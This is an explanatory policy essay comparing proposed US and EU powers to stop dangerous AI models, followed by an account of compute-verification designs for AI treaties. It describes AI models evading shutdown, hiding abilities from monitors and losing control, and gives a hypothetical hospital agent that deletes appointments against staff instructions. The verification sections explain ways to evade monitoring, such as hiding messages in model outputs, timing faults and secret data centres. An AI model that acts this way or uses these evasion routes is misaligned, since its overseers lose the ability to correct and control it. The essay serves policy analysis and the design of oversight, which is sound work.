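Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. They would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their computer systems and buildings, including data centres. The secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed.

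The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office adds that the agency would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who tried to get round the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

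The best argument for permits is that they work before a dangerous model exists. A finished model can leak, and a very capable one might resist being switched off, so a power to stop it could come too late. The department could also move the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. A cabinet secretary answers to a President whom voters can remove. An agency that can only publish its concerns leaves the decision to unelected company executives, who lose money by stopping.

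But the bill would concentrate far more power in one department than any of the other laws. The same secretary could see every frontier developer's secrets, decide which developers needed permission, and grant or refuse it. A board of experts would give independent advice, but the secretary would not have to follow it. Some mistakes would also be permanent, because a court could lift a shutdown but could not restore a model that the government had destroyed.

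The current Congress is very unlikely to pass the bill before it lapses in January 2027. Democrats will have a majority in the next Congress and could reintroduce it, though Wilkins doubts that the moderates support it yet. President Trump could also veto it.

### An emergency order from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Lieu's office argues that AI systems need kill switches and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off a single user, stop the model from answering, or shut it down entirely.

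An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, warns users where it can, and preserves the model's weights and operating records.
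4. The department verifies that the company has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

The case for this design is that companies would have to build the off-switch before they needed it, and officials would know whom to call. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the weights would be preserved, the company could restore a model stopped by mistake.

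The definition of an incident is the weak point. One kind, which is clear enough, occurs when a model does something its developer or operator did not intend and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million. The other kinds require no harm. They include interference with a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One example of such a scenario is a model disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context". Models disobey instructions fairly often, and many of their users work in hospitals, banks or power companies.

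The bill would let the Secretary act on a trivial malfunction but not on an alarming test result, because it doesn't count incidents during structured testing. If testers found that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not act. The jailbreak that led to the June order probably would not have qualified either, since Amazon's researchers were testing the model and caused no damage.

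It also sets no expiry date for an order and does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the power could spread to smaller developers without a new vote in Congress. But if the $100 million threshold stayed the same as computing got cheaper, a developer could train a larger model without reaching it.

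The fines would hurt smaller companies more. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not survive fines of $20 million a day for long. One with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might choose to pay the fines and keep its model running. The government could also ask a district court to enforce the order.

### A judge's approval under Anthropic's draft

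Anthropic privately showed a draft AI safety bill to congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if there is a foreseeable and imminent risk that it will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

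Independent evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then need an order from a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

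This is almost the reverse of the D.C. Circuit's approach in the Pentagon case, where the majority largely left it to the executive to weigh security risks. Anyone who has seen officials call a company a threat and then look for evidence has good reason to want a judge involved from the start, because the official would have to produce the evidence before the company lost its customers. Judges also don't need licences or contracts from the government, and the President can't dismiss them.

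The draft is much narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the standard as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and does not mention imminence. It also reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework listed a fourth danger, AI that accelerates the development of AI. The draft addresses that danger separately, not as a ground for blocking a model.

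### The safety advocates' objections and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. Hashim adds that an evaluator would need no licence and could certify itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering companies "the least bothersome audits available". Weak audits would also undermine the blocking power, because the department would struggle to convince a judge of a danger that nobody had tested for.

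The critics also objected to the draft's effect on state law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Hashim says it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

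Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered these criticisms in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the casualty threshold came from California law. He also said the company would rewrite the part on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

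Cimino defended the courts' role in blocking AI models but was open to changing the standard for doing so. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they already can over dangerous workplaces.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge. He also thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of its own government more than its fear of other companies' models. That fear is understandable after what happened to Anthropic in February and June, but it doesn't justify making every other company's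 models hard to stop.

Cimino's workplace comparison suggests a compromise. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Department can ask a district court to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. The judge can issue an order without first hearing the employer, but only for up to five days. A similar rule for AI would let a judge stop a model on the day officials asked, then hear both sides within the week.

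That would address most of the complaint about speed, but not the one about imminence. Suppose tests show that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and nobody has yet tried to use it that way. The possible harm is enormous, but a judge might reasonably decide that it is not imminent. Congress could keep the judge's role but change the standard, for example to whether the model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards do not adequately control. Cimino described Anthropic's aim in almost the same terms.

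### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Act gives these powers exclusively to the Commission, which works through its AI Office, so national governments can't use them.

The office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of outside scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert about a particular risk. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding. If that isn't enough, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. Such a request is enforceable, since a company that ignores it can be fined up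 to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the heaviest fines under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The Act's procedural protections come from an EU regulation on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

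Supporters can argue that this combines the advantages of the American designs. The Commission can act on a test result before anyone is hurt, and it has milder options than a shutdown. The company usually gets a hearing first, and no national government can use the power on its own against a domestic critic. Frontier developers would also find it hard to dismiss the Commission's demands, because few can afford to lose the European market.

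The legal standard is loose, however. The Commission can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawing or recalling a model is a more severe measure, but the Act requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence.

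CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills define a catastrophe by high death tolls and large amounts of damage, while the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Those additional harms are real, but people disagree about them along political lines far more than about nerve gas.

### Acting early and resisting favouritism

The choice between a powerful agency and a court depends partly on which mistake seems worse. If a model could help kill thousands of people, a week's delay in stopping it might do far more harm than wrongly shutting down a harmless product for a week. Supporters of the Ban Superintelligence Act would say that this is enough reason to choose a powerful agency. But officials who are allowed to act on weak evidence will sometimes act without any evidence.

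Judges are slower, though not always as slow as critics fear. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours. They have more difficulty with the technical questions. A judge who must decide "without deference" whether a model can escape its developer's controls will hear experts from both sides, and the company's experts will usually know the model better. A court with its own technical adviser would be better placed to decide.

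Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are published, so a decision about such a model helps only if it comes before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act would always require a decision before release for advanced models. The Commission and Anthropic's court could make one if they learned of the danger in time.

### Proposals to bind the state

Several writers have proposed limits on any power to stop a model. Dario Amodei's June proposal, an early example, included outside assessments and protection against favouritism.

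Amodei (2026) returned to legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles for new laws. They include testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and evaluators who work inside companies with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators could give a court far better evidence than periodic visits, which would partly answer the critics of Anthropic's draft.

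Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would give officials less power. Under his 2025 framework for private governance, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. An official with a grudge could then threaten a company's legal protection, but not its right to operate. However, a reckless developer could decline to take part and still release its model.

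In the libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that policymakers have rushed to restrain AI companies while leaving few clear limits on the government's power to sanction them. He considers limits on the government just as urgent, because companies that fear arbitrary sanctions may stop saying things the Constitution protects. Cato had already objected in June that the administration forced Anthropic's models offline without public explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation often disagrees with Cato about regulating business, but in its *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) similarly call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and possibly unconstitutional.

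A law could address these concerns by listing every permitted ground for a sanction, requiring written reasons and setting an expiry date. It could also stop officials from punishing the same conduct again under another statute, which they could do after losing one of the Pentagon cases. The AI Kill Switch Act lists its grounds, but the list is broad and the Act lacks the other protections.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This avoids waiting years for the Supreme Court to decide the question. It also makes sense as policy, because courts developed those protections to keep officials from using permits to silence critics.

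The best-known set of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to go to court to ban a film and prove that the law did not protect it. Any ban before the court's decision could last only for a short, fixed period, and the court had to decide promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court also rejected a law that gave a mayor no clear standard for refusing newspaper box permits.

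A court has already applied these rules to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because the controls gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the controls before the court reached a new decision, so Bernstein's argument never became binding precedent.

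The First Amendment argument would also be weaker for model weights, because people can read source code but hardly anyone can read billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions even on source code, and that a model's answers are generally not protected human expression. If so, Congress could license weights without adopting the *Freedman* rules, and Vagle would have to defend those rules as good policy.

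Applying those rules to the Ban Superintelligence Act would change it a great deal. The department would have to decide on each permit by a deadline and go to court if it wanted to refuse one. The Act's supporters could fairly object that a film shown by mistake does limited harm, whereas a dangerous model released because a judge missed a deadline might do a lot. Congress could address that objection by requiring the model to stay offline until the judge ruled, but still making the government prove its case.

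### A company that has criticised the government

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company publicly accuses the government of spying on its opponents. A week later, one of the company's AI agents, in use at a hospital, deletes a month of appointments after staff told it not to. The hospital restores them from a backup and nobody is hurt. A senior official who resents the criticism sees the incident as a chance to take the model offline.

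The order would probably pass under the Ban Superintelligence Act. Federal agencies normally have to give a company written notice and a chance to correct its behaviour before they suspend its licence, but the official would invoke the exception for public safety. If the company needed a permit for its next model, the department could stall it even more easily by repeatedly asking for more information while competitors moved ahead. Courts can order an agency to make an overdue decision, but they seldom do so quickly. The company would also hesitate to defy a department that could send its executives to prison.

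Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order would take effect at once and might be reversed later. The agent disobeyed an instruction in a hospital, which the official could call a loss of control in a high-stakes context. Shutting down the whole model would be disproportionate to some deleted appointments, and the company could appeal on that ground. Its first appeal would go to the Secretary who signed the order, and the model would stay offline in the meantime.

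The D.C. Circuit could suspend the order, but in September that court accepted the Pentagon's account of its own motives. An appeals court also normally works from the file the agency gives it. Proving retaliation often takes emails and testimony, which a district court is better placed to obtain. The Secretary's report to Congress might help, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

Anthropic's draft would block the order. The missing appointments don't suggest an imminent risk to more than 50 lives, and a judge who owed the department no deference would probably dismiss the request within days. The company's model would stay online throughout.

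The official might then try another law. According to Stanciuc, the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino said that it "doesn't replace" the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the official could avoid needing a judge's approval by sending the company an export letter like the one in June. To prevent this, Congress would have to say explicitly that an order stopping a model needs a judge's approval whatever law the official uses.

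In Europe, the likely result is a delay. If the critic's target were the Commission and the resentful official worked there, the Commission would have to give its grounds in writing and normally wait at least 10 working days for the company's answer. One hospital's lost appointments would also be weak evidence of a risk to the whole EU. The official could try to invoke urgency, or switch to a vaguer charge, such as that the company's chatbot manipulates voters.

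The company could ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure and suspend it in the meantime. One ground for annulment is "misuse of powers", which covers an official act whose main purpose differs from its stated one. The company would need objective evidence of the real purpose, so it might be unable to prove misuse by a careful official.

A national minister with the same grudge could not use the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, but might find another law to use. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. There is no sign that the authority, which is independent of the government, was retaliating. But the episode shows that a regulator can take a model offline under a law that has no provisions on stopping models.

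Threats are harder to control than orders because a court has no order to review, as with informal pressure on a cloud company. An official could call the company and mention the hospital, the permit or the fine of $20 million a day, then suggest that its chief executive say less in public. Mowshowitz, who wants a fast shutdown power, singles out such threats as a serious risk. Requiring officials to record every contact with a developer about restricting its models would help, especially if breaking that rule counted against the government in court.

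An official could also show favouritism by leaving a dangerous model alone because it belonged to a company the official liked. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" act but does not have to. The Commission has similar discretion, though the scientific panel's alerts would make a European official's failure to act harder to explain. Anthropic's draft has the most serious gap, because only the Commerce Department could ask the court to stop a model and the draft would close the route through state courts. Letting a state attorney general bring the same evidence to the same judge would make it harder for one department to protect a company it favoured.

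## Verifying computing use without seeing its contents

A law for stopping dangerous AI models is of little use if officials can't find out what developers are running. Cloud companies' billing records aren't enough to show this, and more detailed records, such as training code and users' conversations, would expose trade secrets and private information. Engineers are therefore working on ways for a verifier to learn only whether a developer followed a rule. Most of their designs are meant for use between rival states, so they may not protect citizens and companies from their own government.

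### Learning only the result

In the basic approach described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), one party runs a program on its private data, and the other receives the result with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, including things unrelated to the rule. A program can reveal much less, and both sides can read it beforehand to check that it releases only the answer.

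Outside testers of an AI model usually have to show the developer their questions, or the developer has to hand over the model's weights. Google DeepMind avoided both in a 2026 pilot, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and an auditing group, AVERI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same software, PySyft, in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2.

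The Google pilot used confidential computing, the sealed hardware that cloud companies already offer. Users have to trust whoever designed the hardware, and the pilot ran in Google's own cloud. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current versions are generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. Harack thinks the technique is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

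### The MIRI design, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a verification system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the working paper in June. The system is meant for a future treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

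Suppose a treaty allows data centres to run only registered models. The operator of a data centre, whom Cankaya calls the "prover", has to convince a verifier from the other country that it is complying:

1. **Network taps record the traffic.** A tap is a small device on a cable that copies the data passing through. Taps cover every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. **The taps send the verifier signed hashes.** A hash is a short code that a fixed formula produces from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash unless the data are easy to guess. The signature shows which tap produced it. The verifier now has a fixed record of data it has never seen.
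3. **The operator keeps the original data.** It also writes a manifest, a list of what it says each batch of data was, such as the answer to a customer's question.
4. **The verifier issues random challenges.** It picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the data behind them. The operator can't substitute more innocent data, because their hashes would not match.
5. **Machines from both sides repeat the work.** The operator feeds the data into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. At least three separate systems work there: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the hashes, runs the declared job again, compares the output with the original and checks whether the job broke a rule.
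6. **The verifier gets an answer in an agreed format.** The systems compare their verdicts, and an answer leaves only if they match. If nothing is wrong, the answer may simply list the hashes they checked. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An operator that can't produce the right data fails the check. If the repeated job gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

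The taps can be simple because they only record, and the system limits costs by repeating only a small sample of jobs. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would use existing types of components, so operators could add it to data centres they have already built.

### How many jobs to check

Suppose an operator misdeclares 1% of its jobs and the verifier checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest job. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of catching at least one misdeclared job is:

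1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

If the operator misdeclares only 0.1% of its jobs, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one of them falls to 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26%. The verifier would need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

These figures depend on the share of misdeclared jobs and the number of checks, but hardly at all on how many jobs the data centre runs. This makes sampling practical for very large data centres, but a small share of their work can still be a large number of jobs. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. An operator that misdeclared 0.1% of those requests would hide 17 million a day, and 300 checks a day would probably miss them all on any one day. If the operator continued for ten days, the verifier would make 3,000 checks and have a 95% chance of catching it.

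The calculation assumes that every check of a misdeclared job exposes it. If only half of those checks did, 300 checks would catch an operator misdeclaring 1% of its jobs about 78% of the time, not 95%. Sampling would also almost certainly miss a secret training run that counted as one job among billions, so Cankaya prefers to sample much smaller units, such as a single pass of data through a model.

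Sampling can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. For example, if a company expected to gain $100 million by cheating and had a 26% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $386 million. If the chance were 95%, a penalty of a little over $105 million would be enough. A treaty has no court that can simply impose such a fine, so the penalty might be the collapse of the agreement or a new arms race.

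### Limits on the verifier

Each part of the system restricts both the operator and the verifier.

| Part | What the operator can't do unnoticed | What the verifier can't do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Change a record later | Read the data |
| Split cables | Alter the hashes on their way out | Receive anything besides the hashes |
| Random challenges over a one-way link | Prepare only the records that the verifier will check | Use the link to take data out |
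| Recomputation on several systems | Give a false account of a job | Invent a violation |
| Agreed answer | Hide a violation the systems have found | Get extra details |

The verifier's taps handle confidential data, so the operator needs to know exactly what they send out. A passive splitter, sometimes just two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own data and would notice anything extra. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, but there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness.

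A dishonest verifier might still try to hide information in the timing or colour of the light. The operator therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts it to electricity and then back to light with new timing. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal to check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

If the verifier's system produced more than the agreed answer, its output would differ from that of the operator's system, and nothing would be released. A verifier that wanted a different answer would have to ask for a new checking program, which the operator could read and refuse to approve.

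Deliberate faults are harder to stop. The verifier's system could send out one bit of information, a yes or a no, by causing an error at a chosen moment. Twenty bits are enough to single out one customer among a million. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate, and any more would trigger an investigation.

The verifier could also target its challenges at particular people or kinds of files. The hashes don't show which customer a batch of data belongs to, but the verifier might know when a particular person used the service, or the operator's manifest might help it find certain kinds of files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could prevent this. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them into a random number that neither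 could control. The paper uses this method to remove hidden messages from network traffic, but the verifier and operator could also use it to choose which jobs to check.

### Secret data centres and hidden messages

The system can monitor only data centres that the verifier knows about. A state could obey every rule in those and train a forbidden model somewhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that ruling this out would probably require monitoring chip factories and registering every powerful AI chip with an international body. Even with location checks, that would be difficult now that smugglers have moved so many chips.

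Even in a known data centre, the taps record only what enters and leaves. An operator could train a model in secret and keep the results inside for a while, or smuggle them out in ordinary-looking traffic. AI models generate text partly at random, and repeated runs can also differ slightly because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. An operator could use this variation to hide a message in the answers it sends to customers.

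Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape detection this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the cheater controls all the answers.

One solution is to make the repeated job match the original exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict the chips' rounding. The operator has to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model, but the software is not yet efficient.

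The operator could also bypass the cables and send data by radio or through the power lines. Every monitored site would need guards, cameras, sensors and shielding to prevent this. Someone could still bribe or threaten the guards, so Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

False alarms are another problem, because a mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier treated every error as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse, but cheaters could blame faulty equipment if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya leaves the procedure for settling such disputes open.

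### How close the technology is

The MIRI paper is a working draft, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. The unanswered questions include how to install and power the taps securely and where to put the verifier's equipment. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated part of their tap in software but had not tested it in hardware.

Progress on the separate parts is uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress report by Amodo Design, an engineering company that is building prototypes. According to that report, methods for repeating jobs had improved a lot, but securing the computers that would repeat them, reporting the results, installing taps safely and auditing sites in person were all "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking the recomputation system to find its weaknesses.

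Amodo has also tested memory wiping, which could stop an operator from keeping secret results inside its servers. The operator fills the memory with numbers that the verifier can predict, then has to read some of them back quickly. It can do this only if the numbers have replaced whatever was there before. samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks, but could take more than 24 hours with them. Few operators would accept a day's interruption often.

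Measuring electricity is much less intrusive, because it reveals nothing about what a customer wrote. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a program that used a chip's electric current to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to it. But a chip can do two jobs at once, and a determined cheater can disguise one as the other. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. Repeating the declared work and imposing other restrictions reduced that figure to about 6%. A verifier that wants strong evidence therefore still needs to process some of the operator's data.

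Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the verifier to have its own computers in the operator's building. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. But producing one takes a lot of computing time. In one experiment, a chip took 803 seconds to prove that a medium-sized language model had processed one text correctly.

Sampling makes even this amount of computation manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for the example fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. Proofs for a model 100 times larger might take ten times as long. Existing proof systems also don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding, and they usually reveal the model's general structure.

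Experts disagree widely about how soon any of this could work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for verification built into chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The MIRI design doesn't need new chips, which should save time. Harack thinks that simpler systems could start with existing technology, while a more robust one would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

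### Protection from one's own government

Cankaya assumes that each government in a treaty may be colluding with all its domestic companies. This is sensible if China wants to know whether the American government and American developers are cheating together. The system then protects American secrets from China, but it isn't designed to protect an American citizen from the American government.

Suppose Congress nevertheless adopted the system at home, with a federal agency as the verifier and AI companies as operators. If a company was willing to resist improper requests, its customers would be fairly well protected. Officials would have hashes and short answers rather than a database of conversations. The company would notice every challenge and could read every checking program. If an official asked for something the law did not allow, the company could use the request as evidence in court.

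This protection depends on the law, which a government can change. Under a treaty, the other country would have to agree to a new checking program. At home, Congress could order companies to approve one and forbid them to tell their customers. The program might at first check only for unregistered models, and later look for people who had asked a chatbot for help organising a protest. Its report could be just as short in both cases, and every machine would be working correctly. Strictly limiting how much the program can report is therefore not enough if officials can freely choose what it looks for.

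Two proposed features of verification systems would make scope creep technically easier. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to search old records with new software, because a cheater can't predict what future software will detect. Harack hopes that one system could check compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements. Both features would also save money and help to catch cheats. The technology has a precedent in lawful interception, where about 100 American service providers already use a monitoring device to help them comply with wiretap law.

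The stored data are a further risk. For as long as the verifier may issue a challenge, the operator has to keep users' questions and answers that it might otherwise have deleted, or be able to reproduce them. Police or intelligence agencies could demand this data under other laws without using the verification system, and hackers would have more to steal.

If a company secretly cooperates with the government, the system gives the company's customers almost no protection. The operator's and the verifier's computers would agree because both sides would want the same thing. The third party's computers could block an improper answer if neither the government nor the company controlled them. But the company has the original data and could give that data to the government directly. Only outside safeguards, such as access logs, whistleblowers and courts, could expose this.

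A domestic law could reduce these risks by limiting what the government may check, for example to whether a company is running a registered model or how much computing a training run used. Searching conversations for forbidden uses would reveal much more about individuals and require judging what people meant. Cankaya argues that computing totals alone are too crude to catch a state determined to cheat. But a government checking its own companies can also send inspectors, question employees and go to court for documents, so it has less need to examine the content of every kind of computing job.

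The law could also give the third set of computers to a court-appointed body, and require the agency to publish the hash of each approved checking program. Outsiders could not read the program from its hash, but they would know when the program had changed, and a judge could check that the agency was using the approved version. The law could also require companies to delete the stored data after a few weeks. With 300 checks a day, a verifier would still be almost certain to catch a company that misdeclared 0.1% of its jobs throughout a month, but the verifier could no longer search older records with better software.
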